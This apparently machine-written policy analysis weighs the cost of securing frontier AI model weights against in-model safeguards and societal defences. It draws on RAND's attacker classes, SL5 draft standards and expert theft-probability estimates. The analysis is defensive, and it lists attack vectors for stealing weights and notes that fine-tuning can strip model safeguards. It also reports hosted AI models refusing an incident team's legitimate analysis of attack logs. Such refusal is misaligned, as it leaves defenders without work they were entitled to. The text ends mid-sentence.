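# Cost-effectiveness of securing AI model weights compared with safeguards inside the model and defences in society

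## What would a fair cost comparison have to measure?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, so developers of frontier models (the most capable systems of their time) try to keep the weights secret. Money to limit the harm from theft can be spent on security to prevent it, on safeguards built into the weights and copied with them, or on defences in society, such as protective equipment against epidemics or software with fewer security flaws. A comparison has to estimate how much each option reduces expected harm per dollar. This is difficult because the three act at different times and on different parts of the harm.

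### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why it focuses on the weights rather than other parts of an AI system. The weights are the product of the data, algorithms and computing time used in training. The computing time alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants an equal model without stealing one has to pay for all of this again. A thief who has the weights needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

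Newer models can be harder to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators. Getting that many accelerators is a real obstacle for a lone hacker but hardly one for a state.

Customers normally use a frontier model through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can log or refuse their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. These controls are not part of the weights file, so a thief can run the stolen model on other hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

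Safeguards inside the weights survive the theft at first, but the thief can try to remove them by retraining the copy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a modest set of examples, has already stripped safeguards from models with public weights and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. Training a model to refuse is therefore a weaker protection than keeping the knowledge out of it. Developers can leave restricted pathogen sequences out of the training data, or "lock" the weights by altering them so that later fine-tuning recovers less.

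Societal defences work whether or not a model's weights have been stolen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates controls inside the model from societal defences, such as tools that patch critical infrastructure quickly and genetic sequencing of wastewater to catch an epidemic early. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes safeguards on a developer's service, which make misuse harder because people have to evade them, from societal measures, which lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm if it does. A thief with the weights has no service safeguards to evade, so a cost comparison should count no protection from them after a theft but should still count the effect of societal measures.

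### Five classes of attacker

How much security is enough depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
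| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most |
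| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: can plausibly claim to thwart most |

Insiders don't fit neatly in OC3, because they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but start with access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar level of investment.

The claims in the right-hand column become more cautious further down, and theft remains possible at every level, since even an SL5 system is not guaranteed to stop every OC5 operation. The budget column does not show the cost of a single theft. RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the capability did. A defence that adds $1 million to an attacker's costs may deter a syndicate but have little effect on an intelligence agency.

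### The accounting equation

The three defences fit into one sum:

$$\text{residual risk} = \sum_{a}\sum_{k} q_a \, H_{a,k}\,(1-m_{a,k})\,(1-r_k) \;+\; \sum_{k} B_k\,(1-r_k)$$

Here *a* indexes attacker classes and *k* indexes kinds of harm, such as pandemics or cyberattacks. Residual risk is the expected annual harm that remains with a given set of defences in place.

The annual theft probability, *q*, is the chance that a given attacker class steals a given developer's weights within a year, at a stated security level. Security spending works by lowering it. It is a figure for the year and not for one attempt: ten independent operations with a 2% chance each add up to an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. (RAND's own feasibility scores rate single steps of an attack, which is something else again.)

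The extra harm per theft, *H*, is the harm a theft causes beyond what would have happened without it, before the other defences act. A thief who would soon have had an equally capable model anyway gains only the time until then, called the catch-up time. Commey uses a simple model in which an actor obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the sum of the rates for every route: its own development, theft, leaks, foreign releases, and distillation (training a new model on another's outputs). The chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95, which gives a chance of 39% after one year and 15% after two.

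For *H*, though, we have to subtract theft from λ, because *H* depends on how the thief would have fared without it. Say theft accounts for 0.20 of the 0.95, a share made up for this example. The average wait is then 16 months without theft and a little under 13 with it, so perfect security would delay this actor by a little over three months on average. That delay may be worth a great deal or very little, depending on what the actor would do with the time, but it is much less than keeping the model out of their hands altogether.

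The in-model share prevented, *m*, is the fraction of that extra harm that safeguards in the weights prevent. It needs a separate value for each attacker class, because removing a safeguard takes skill. Commey assumes, for illustration, that default safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and give no protection against sophisticated adversaries. The value of *m* also varies with the type of harm, since filtering out virology data doesn't prevent cyberattacks.

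The societal share prevented, *r*, is the fraction of harm of a given kind that a societal defence stops. Baseline harm, *B*, is the annual harm of the same kind that is unrelated to the theft, such as harm from natural pandemics or ordinary cybercrime. The share *r* appears twice because a respirator or a patched server reduces baseline harm as well as harm from the theft.

A single line with invented numbers shows how the pieces interact. Take one attacker class and one kind of harm, with a 10% annual chance of theft, $2 billion of extra harm per theft, *m* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and baseline harm of $1 billion a year:

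$$0.10 \times \$2{,}000\text{m} \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \;+\; \$1{,}000\text{m} \times 0.8 \;=\; \$80\text{m} + \$800\text{m} \;=\; \$880\text{m}$$

Halving the chance of theft to 5% saves $40 million a year. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.75 also saves $40 million. Raising *r* by just five points, from 0.20 to 0.25, saves $55 million, of which only $5 million has anything to do with the stolen model. Doing the two theft-specific things together saves $60 million and not $80 million, because the safeguards then apply to a theft that has become less likely. The general pattern is easy to see if one asks what a small change in each quantity is worth:

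- a lower *q* is worth *H*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) per unit;
- a higher *m* is worth *qH*(1 − *r*);
- a higher *r* is worth *qH*(1 − *m*) + *B*.

Safeguards and security each become less valuable as the other improves, while societal defence keeps most of its value however good the other two are, provided that *B* is large.

The equation credits only societal defence with benefits unrelated to theft, but a complete account would credit the other two as well. Security strong enough to stop a thief also makes sabotage harder, and a model without dangerous knowledge is also safer to offer to ordinary customers. The equation also gives *r* the same value for harm with and without the stolen model, which overstates the benefit of societal defence if a capable model helps an attacker find ways around it.

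### What a dollar buys

Cost-effectiveness here is the annual harm averted divided by the annual cost. If each of the three improvements above cost $10 million a year, security and in-model safeguards would each avert $4 of harm per dollar, and societal defence would avert $5.50. If baseline harm is set to zero, the societal figure falls to 50 cents. Anyone comparing the three therefore has to state whether they count baseline harm. Otherwise, a reader could take a good argument for pandemic preparedness in general as a good argument that it is the solution to stolen weights.

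To calculate annual cost, a one-off expense such as a secure building has to be spread over the years of its use. Some of the largest costs never appear in a security budget. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes the view that protecting AI systems from sophisticated state attackers would slow research so much that it is not worth the effort. He calls this view reasonable, but argues that protection is sometimes worth it and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. If the sceptics are right about the slowdown, the lost research should be counted in the annual cost.

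Safeguards have hidden costs of the same sort. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team finished the analysis on a model it ran itself. Those safeguards were on a hosted service, but a model without offensive cyber knowledge could fail a defender in much the same way, and nobody has estimated the cost of such failures.

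Spending decisions should depend on how much harm the next dollar would avert. Suppose a developer's first $10 million a year of security averts $100 million of harm and the next $90 million averts another $45 million. The whole programme returns $1.45 per dollar, but the last $90 million returns only 50 cents per dollar. If biodefence returns a dollar on its next dollar, the $90 million should go there, even though the security programme averages $1.45.

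Security costs probably behave like this. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied RAND's five levels to research know-how and found that many level 2 measures cost little relative to their benefit. They expect level 3 to constrain daily work noticeably, and levels 4 and 5 to impose constraints that reshape how an organisation operates. They also think the strain is worse for know-how than for weights, which a developer can keep in a few guarded places, so costs should rise more gently for weights. Even so, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars.

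Weight security improves in large steps, which complicates the comparison. RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights and warns that strong protection against one category of attack does nothing about the others. A developer who pays for half of SL4 may have bought almost no protection against OC4, because the attacker can use a route that is still open. An estimate of what the next dollar buys in weight security therefore often has to be based on the cost and benefit of the next complete step.

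### Whose dollar

A company and a society can look at the same measure and get different ratios. Commey writes a laboratory's objective as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that it bears itself. Carried over to security spending, that gives

$$\text{society's ratio} = \frac{\Delta R}{C}, \qquad \text{company's ratio} = \frac{\chi\,\Delta R + \Delta V}{C}$$

where Δ*R* is the harm averted, *C* the cost and Δ*V* the commercial loss that the company avoids by keeping its model to itself. Take the security improvement that averts $40 million for $10 million. If the company bears 5% of the harm and protects $5 million of commercial value, it gets back $7 million for its $10 million and declines, although society would gain four times the cost.

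IFP gives this as one of two reasons why the market will not supply enough security. Its example is a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in wartime, which do not affect the company's profits in peacetime. The other reason is competition, since a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. A single company has even less reason to fund societal defence, because Δ*V* is close to zero and the benefit goes to everybody.

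A company may also prefer more restriction than society would choose. Commey notes that keeping a model behind a paid service protects subscription revenue and control over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. The amount a developer chooses to spend on securing its weights is therefore poor evidence of that security's value to the public, which could be higher or lower.

### What researchers have modelled so far

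No published model appears to include weight security, in-model safeguards and societal defence in a single cost calculation, though several studies cover parts of one.

RAND's account of attackers and the measures that should stop them is the fullest, but it gives no annual theft probabilities and excludes harm mitigation after a theft. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* links the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they do. These are most of the inputs needed to estimate *H* and *r*, but the paper covers only misuse of a hosted service.

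Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank measures by cost-effectiveness in *AI Security Priorities*. They gathered more than 20 experts, had 14 of them score priorities in a workshop and asked seven others how hard each would be to carry out. "Cost" in their ranking means effort in a broad sense, including coordination and organisational complexity, and the score also reflects how much others are already working on the problem. An open hub of security resources came first, and specifications for red-teaming (paid attempts to break in) came second. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells red-teaming, which they disclose, but the experts' scores set the ranking. Tamper-proof hardware for weights and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, both made the top ten for importance but not for cost-effectiveness. This suggests, at least weakly, that the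 measures closest to the weights are among the more expensive ones. However, the ranking is based on opinions, contains no dollar figures and leaves out biodefence.

The equation above treats *q* as a fixed number for each level of security, but real attackers respond to what defenders do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this response. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other reacts. Here, a defender divides investment between discovering weaknesses and responding to break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all of the extra money into response, for a total cost of 4.10 in the model's units, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can only buy discovery. When attacks cost somewhat more, both are worth buying. Once attacks are expensive enough, the existing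 defences deter them and the defender buys nothing more. The best use of extra money therefore depends on the attacker's costs, even within one category of defence.

Commey's model comes closest to a full comparison. It compares four ways of handling a finished AI system: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. It weighs benefits against harm from sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries, and includes theft as one way an adversary can get a substitute. But it has no budget, so nobody in the model can make theft less likely by spending more on security.

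Its results also show the limits of such calculations. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, controlled access was the best policy in 18.3% of cases. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3% when he widened them, so the result depended heavily on the ranges chosen. He lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured. The first is how long a sophisticated actor would take to obtain an adequate substitute, and without that figure *H* can't be calculated.

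## What does it cost to protect weights at each security level?

Nobody appears to have published a price for SL3 or SL4. For SL5 there are two figures, one for the cost of the facilities and one for the share of a company's budget that SL5 would take up, and both are experts' guesses. At least for SL5, it is much clearer what a developer would have to buy than how much it would cost.

### What has to be bought

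A developer gets to SL3 largely by making it hard to copy the weights in bulk. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't need free access to the whole weights file, so a company can have staff run the model through a copy-resistant interface. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, thinks the main job is restricting the high-bandwidth internet connections that leave the data centre. Insiders are the other difficulty. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024, and a thief needs access through only one of them. Most of the burden of SL3 therefore probably comes from paying engineers, monitoring, and the inconvenience to researchers who lose direct access.

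The price of SL4 is the hardest to estimate, because public discussion tends to skip from SL3 to SL5. Companies seem able to reach SL4 on their own. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that SL5 needs industry and government to work together, unlike SL4 and below. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, and previously worked on security at the AI company Anthropic. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he thought that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5.

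*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of SL5. It is the first draft of a standard by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a full list would be longer.

Under the draft, everything happens on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within that network hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. This limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails, because an undetected thief would need too long to get the weights out.

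Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company wants the limit to make stealing them take ten years. The enclave can then send out about 6.3 kilobytes a second, or roughly a thousand words of English, shared among everyone who uses the model. That is plenty for a team of researchers reading answers but very little for a product with millions of users, and it could slow the work if thousands of copies of the model were doing research at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, and moving systems that use a lot of data inside it.

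The buildings follow ICD 705, the US standard for rooms for handling secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure with radio shielding and separate power conditioning, because computers give off signals that a capable state can pick up and interpret from outside. The standard bans windows unless safety codes require them, and bans all wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need their own shielding.

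The chips may take longest. Under the draft, AI accelerators have to encrypt the data that passes between them, keep the host computer out of their memory, run only authorised code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the central processor for some of these protections, and that commercial vendors don't design against physical attacks. Chip makers have to add these features before a design goes to manufacture, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them years earlier.

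The draft also sorts every job into five levels of sensitivity. Only staff at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and always with a second authorised person present. The company screens them again every 13 months. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must first pass testing and get a cryptographic signature. This could slow research on large models enough to cost more than building the secure areas.

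### The prices that exist

IFP's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities is part of a proposal for the US government to own the sites and run them through public-private partnerships, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Smaller pilot sites, able to run models but not to train them from scratch, would come first. IFP doesn't say how many facilities the estimate covers, how large they would be, or how much of the total is for security rather than for a data centre that somebody would have built anyway.

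That last gap matters a great deal, because ordinary AI data centres also cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, modelled a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment and put its cost at $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff, tax and the purchase costs spread over time. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the equipment has to be replaced after three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

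Epoch AI spreads purchase costs over time by counting each dollar spent on servers and networking as 24 cents a year and each dollar spent on buildings as 13 cents. If equipment makes up $6.5 billion of the $8.5 billion (an assumption made here), the equipment cost about $27 billion to buy. An ordinary gigawatt site therefore falls within IFP's range even without shielded walls. If the secure site replaces one that a company would have built anyway, only the difference in price counts as a cost of security, but the whole sum counts if the site stands idle as an emergency refuge for dangerous models.

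A published price premium for shielded government facilities would help to separate the two, but there doesn't seem to be one for anything like an AI data centre. Developers don't appear to publish their security budgets either, so the nearest substitute is headcount. Jeffrey Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double.

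We can work out what a given overhead would cost. On Epoch AI's central figure, adding 1% to the cost of running a gigawatt site comes to $85 million a year. The table applies this figure to four kinds of spending to show which add up quickly. All the assumptions in the table are invented.

| Extra cost | Illustrative assumption | Cost per year | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $1 billion of shielding and secure entrances | $130 million | 1.5% |
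| Chips and networking | Security features add 5% to the $6.5 billion a year for equipment | $325 million | 3.8% |
| Staff | 500 more people at $400,000 each | $200 million | 2.4% |
| Running costs | Encryption and checks use up 2% of computing capacity | $170 million | 2.0% |
| Total | | $825 million | 9.7% |

Even if the shielding cost $5 billion to build, it would add less than 8% to the annual cost, because buildings last much longer than accelerators. A modest rise in accelerator prices would raise the annual cost more, because a company buys so many of them and replaces them so often.

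Jeffrey Ladish guessed in a 2024 talk that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he said the estimate wasn't well calibrated and gave no breakdown. Security would then cost half as much as everything else combined. For the gigawatt site alone, that is $4.25 billion a year, about five times the total in the table. The estimate is still a reason to think 10% may be far too low, particularly for the first company to attempt SL5, which would have to pay for much of the engineering that later ones could copy.

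### Lost research speed

Brundage thinks that the delay security causes is a bigger burden than its direct costs. Restricting access to the weights limits who can contribute to the work, and fewer people notice mistakes if teams can't discuss their methods with one another.

Suppose the developer with the gigawatt site spends another $3.5 billion a year on researchers and everything else, bringing its research budget to $12 billion. If security slows the work by 10%, the company pays for $1.2 billion of research that it doesn't get. Any slowdown above 7% costs more than the entire $825 million in the table. This estimate is conservative, because a company presumably expects its research to be worth more than it costs.

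Delay also reduces a company's lead. A company that works at three-quarters speed for a year does nine months' work, so it loses a three-month lead over a rival that kept going at full speed. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, and he called a slowdown of around 50% "simply untenable" for a company.

Society probably loses less than the company does. If security slows one company and a rival takes the lead, customers can buy from the rival, which gains part of what the company loses. The loss to society is larger if security slows every developer, or if the rival that takes the lead is the state the security was meant to keep out.

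Security measures can also cost money by delaying construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is over 5% of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to the site's size and the length of the delay, shielding that delays a gigawatt site by six months would cause a loss of about $2.5 billion. This one-off loss is larger than the $1 billion assumed for the shielding itself.

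At SL5, a company that depends on sales of its best model would also lose revenue, and that loss could exceed all of these costs. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so a company can't sell access to a protected model over the internet. In 2025, Thiergart listed it as an open question whether anyone could serve a model at SL5 at all. The draft standard avoids the problem by aiming mainly at a company close to fully automating its own AI research, for which internal use would increasingly be worth more than sales.

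### Is stopping states worth the delay?

There is a good case against trying to protect weights from a leading state, which Brundage sets out before answering it. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. AI companies rely on software, hardware and data from many suppliers, any of which a state could compromise. They also employ many foreign citizens, so requiring government clearances for everyone would drive out people they can't replace. Staff who change jobs take information with them to other companies. On this view, measures strict enough to stop a leading state could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

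Brundage replies that this is mostly an argument against protecting everything. Researchers can remember an algorithmic idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. Most people who use a model never need its weights. A company can therefore guard the weights heavily without restricting most research conversations, and keep the strictest measures for the few models that justify them. RAND's later work on research know-how supports him on this.

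He also thinks companies shouldn't each have to pay for the same inventions. He wants governments and philanthropists to help fund confidential computing that works for full-sized models, and open, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. As evidence that strong protection is compatible with use, he points to nuclear weapons and to the root keys behind secure internet connections, which support a service for billions of people and are rarely stolen.

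The comparison with root keys is weaker than it looks, because a root key is tiny and can stay offline most of the time, whereas weights must stay in the memory of many chips while the model is running. But the later draft standard supports the main argument, since it relies on the same fact about file size when it limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

The draft also shows where costs could fall. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research know-how and model outputs as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage, which is partly why the isolation extends well beyond the enclaves. They say the building requirements depend on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or about these other threats too. A version for weights alone should be cheaper and less disruptive, and it is the right one to compare with other ways to limit the harm from stolen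 weights. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of that version either.

Even this narrower version puts a hard-to-avoid limit on moving data between enclaves. The draft bans direct network connections between them and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted disks. A company that trains a single model across several sites might have to stop, or find a way to train with, say, one exchange of disks a day. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

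### How long SL5 would take

Estimates run from one year to five, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish, citing RAND | As long as five years | Some of the research and development for SL5, counted from about 2024 |
| IFP | Two to three years | A government-led sprint to make SL5 possible, whether or not anyone then uses it |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | Advance preparation, followed by switching SL5 on |
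| Dean | About 12 months | Going from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government effort, in a scenario set in 2027 |

Most of these timelines are more consistent than they look. Five years from 2024 is 2029, the latest date in the task force's target. The draft's six months begin only after companies have spent years on buildings, chips and vetting. Dean's one-year timeline is the exception, since redesigning accelerators alone could take longer. His scenario includes AI systems with superhuman cybersecurity skills, which might speed up the work but would also help attackers.

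All this suggests paying for preparation before deciding whether to use it, which IFP calls "optionality". Chip features and shielded buildings cost money up front, but the strict rules slow researchers only once someone puts them into force. However, the preparation may finish too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, on the default path, AI will reach the thresholds for automated AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

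### Who has to help

Almost everyone who has written about SL5 thinks companies will need the government's help to implement it. Dean reports that in anonymous polls at AI security workshops, security professionals reached a consensus that companies would probably need this help. They agreed somewhat less strongly that SL5 would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. People who attend such workshops may take the threat from states more seriously than their colleagues do, but the draft standard, which developers' own security staff helped to write, also suggests that companies will need government help.

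A private company can't buy everything SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough. Only the government and its contractors can get the best network encryptors. IFP says the government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't reproduce.

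The US government's usual security methods don't suit AI companies well. Thiergart said in 2025 that American clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry and that the usual strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much to be practical. She added that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Somebody has to design less burdensome substitutes, and much of that expense would fall on public budgets, so an estimate based on a company's accounts would leave it out.

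### What developers have promised

When IFP reviewed two companies' public commitments in 2025, both fell well short of SL5. For models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these commitments, so both may have changed by late 2026. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but its acknowledgements state that this doesn't imply endorsement.

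Outsiders also can't easily check voluntary promises. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States enforces security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors inspected a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basics such as multifactor authentication, and the department now requires many contractors to pass independent assessments. An AI developer that announces SL3 without an outside inspection may likewise have paid for less security than SL3 requires.

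Inspection adds to the cost. Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements. Mandatory government standards would give the most security and could protect against states, but they would also burden the industry most. Security conditions for companies that sell AI to the federal government would fall in the middle on both security and burden. Certification run by the industry would be lighter and probably weaker, and voluntary cooperation would impose no burden but improve security only in places. The ratings are qualitative, with no dollar figures. They also couldn't establish which existing regime produces the best security, because so little data is public. The federal programme that approves cloud services lacked staff and fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

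Mandatory rules could nevertheless reduce the ground a company loses by improving security, since its competitors would have to slow down as well. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that common standards weaken the incentive to underinvest if companies trust that their peers have to meet them too. But American rules wouldn't bind developers in China, who could gain ground if their own government required less security.

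## How likely is each class of attacker to steal the weights?

Nobody appears to have published an annual theft probability for each class of attacker. The nearest substitutes are RAND's scores for single steps of an attack, a forecast that defines security levels by how well they hold for two months, a poll at a security workshop and a few forecasting questions. The more usable of these, converted to annual figures, suggest that an attacker who keeps trying has roughly a 5% to 27% chance each year of beating a defence meant to stop attackers of its class. A leading state probably has a higher chance against today's developers, because their defences seem to fall short of the level meant to stop such a state.

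### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included most of them because it found a real case of someone using them. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts knew of cases that aren't public. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each attacker class. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person.

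The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments, so RAND settled on a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. It also disregarded claims contradicted by known attacks.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. These are ten of the 38 vectors:

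| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a flaw that has a patch the target hasn't installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the vendor (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting malicious code in machine-learning software that the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
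| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Picking up signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 38 vectors, none has the top score of 5 for OC1 or OC2, two have it for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about states, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who matter most. The experts also disagreed more about spying, break-ins and supply chains than about ordinary hacking.

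The scores for weights don't apply to other secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for research know-how, with 44 vectors, and their participants rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, amateurs score 1 on all five of RAND's human intelligence vectors.

### Why a score is not a theft probability

RAND counts a vector as successful if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a score above 80% for a state does not mean that the state has more than an 80% chance of stealing them. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any particular defence that the vector is designed to overcome. They also describe the most capable attacker in each class, which matters most in OC3, because that class includes both disgruntled employees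 and criminal syndicates.

Suppose a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success (a score of 4). The whole theft then succeeds 34% of the time. If the attacker has two independent ways of doing each step, both at 70%, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole theft 75% of the time. Both results are consistent with the same scores, and the number of alternatives a real attacker has is unknown. All of these figures should be lower against a developer at SL3, but RAND didn't estimate by how much.

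There is also no public figure for how many operations target AI developers. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a state directs two operations a year at one developer, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the annual probability of theft is 36%, and with ten a year it rises to 89%.

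How often states try to steal weights should depend on what the weights are worth to them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, says another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model. At that price, an operation costing $10 million, the top of the OC4 range, would break even with a 10% chance of success. But Banerjee doubts that the weights would fetch much if models with public weights are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in an unreleased model that a developer uses internally, if it speeds up AI research considerably. On this argument, attempts should concentrate on a developer's newest unreleased model, so the average risk across all its models may be a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

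### The AI 2027 forecast

In Dean's security forecast for AI 2027, a developer is at a given RAND level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its weights in under two months. Dean forecast the levels of two fictional companies representing the leading US and Chinese developers, using decimals to show progress towards the next level.

| Date | Leading US developer | Leading Chinese developer |
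|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 |

These projections date from April 2025, and nobody has checked them against an inspection of a real company. Dean thought the threat from insiders was keeping companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, while Google might already have been at level 3. The jump in China's security level during 2026 depends on the government merging its AI companies into a national project and fearing American sabotage. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the theft pushes the American company to level 4.

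A developer's security level is little guide to a stronger attacker's chance of success. If a developer has reached level 3 but not level 4, an OC3 attempt has at most a 5% chance of success. An OC4 attempt must have more than a 5% chance, or the developer would already be at level 4. The definition sets no upper limit for OC4, so the chance could be 6% or 90%. Thiergart said in 2025 that frontier developers were not protected against states that made them a priority target.

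Insiders matter so much because a few of them may already be spies. Dean supposes that 0.5% of the 1,000 employees with privileged access to a leading American company's research secrets are leaking them to China, which he considers roughly consistent with the rate in the Manhattan Project. Ten people polled at an online security session in January 2025 gave, on average, a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would have at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it chose staff to avoid this. That works out at about 0.36% per researcher, close to Dean's figure.

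If the 0.5% figure also applies to people who can copy weights, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 employees with that ability is compromised. With 50 employees, the chance is 22%. The difference suggests how much a copy-resistant interface could help, though neither figure is the probability of theft, because a compromised employee would still have to get the file out.

### From two months to a year

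If a defence has a chance *s* of holding for *t* months, and each period is independent of the last, the annual theft probability is

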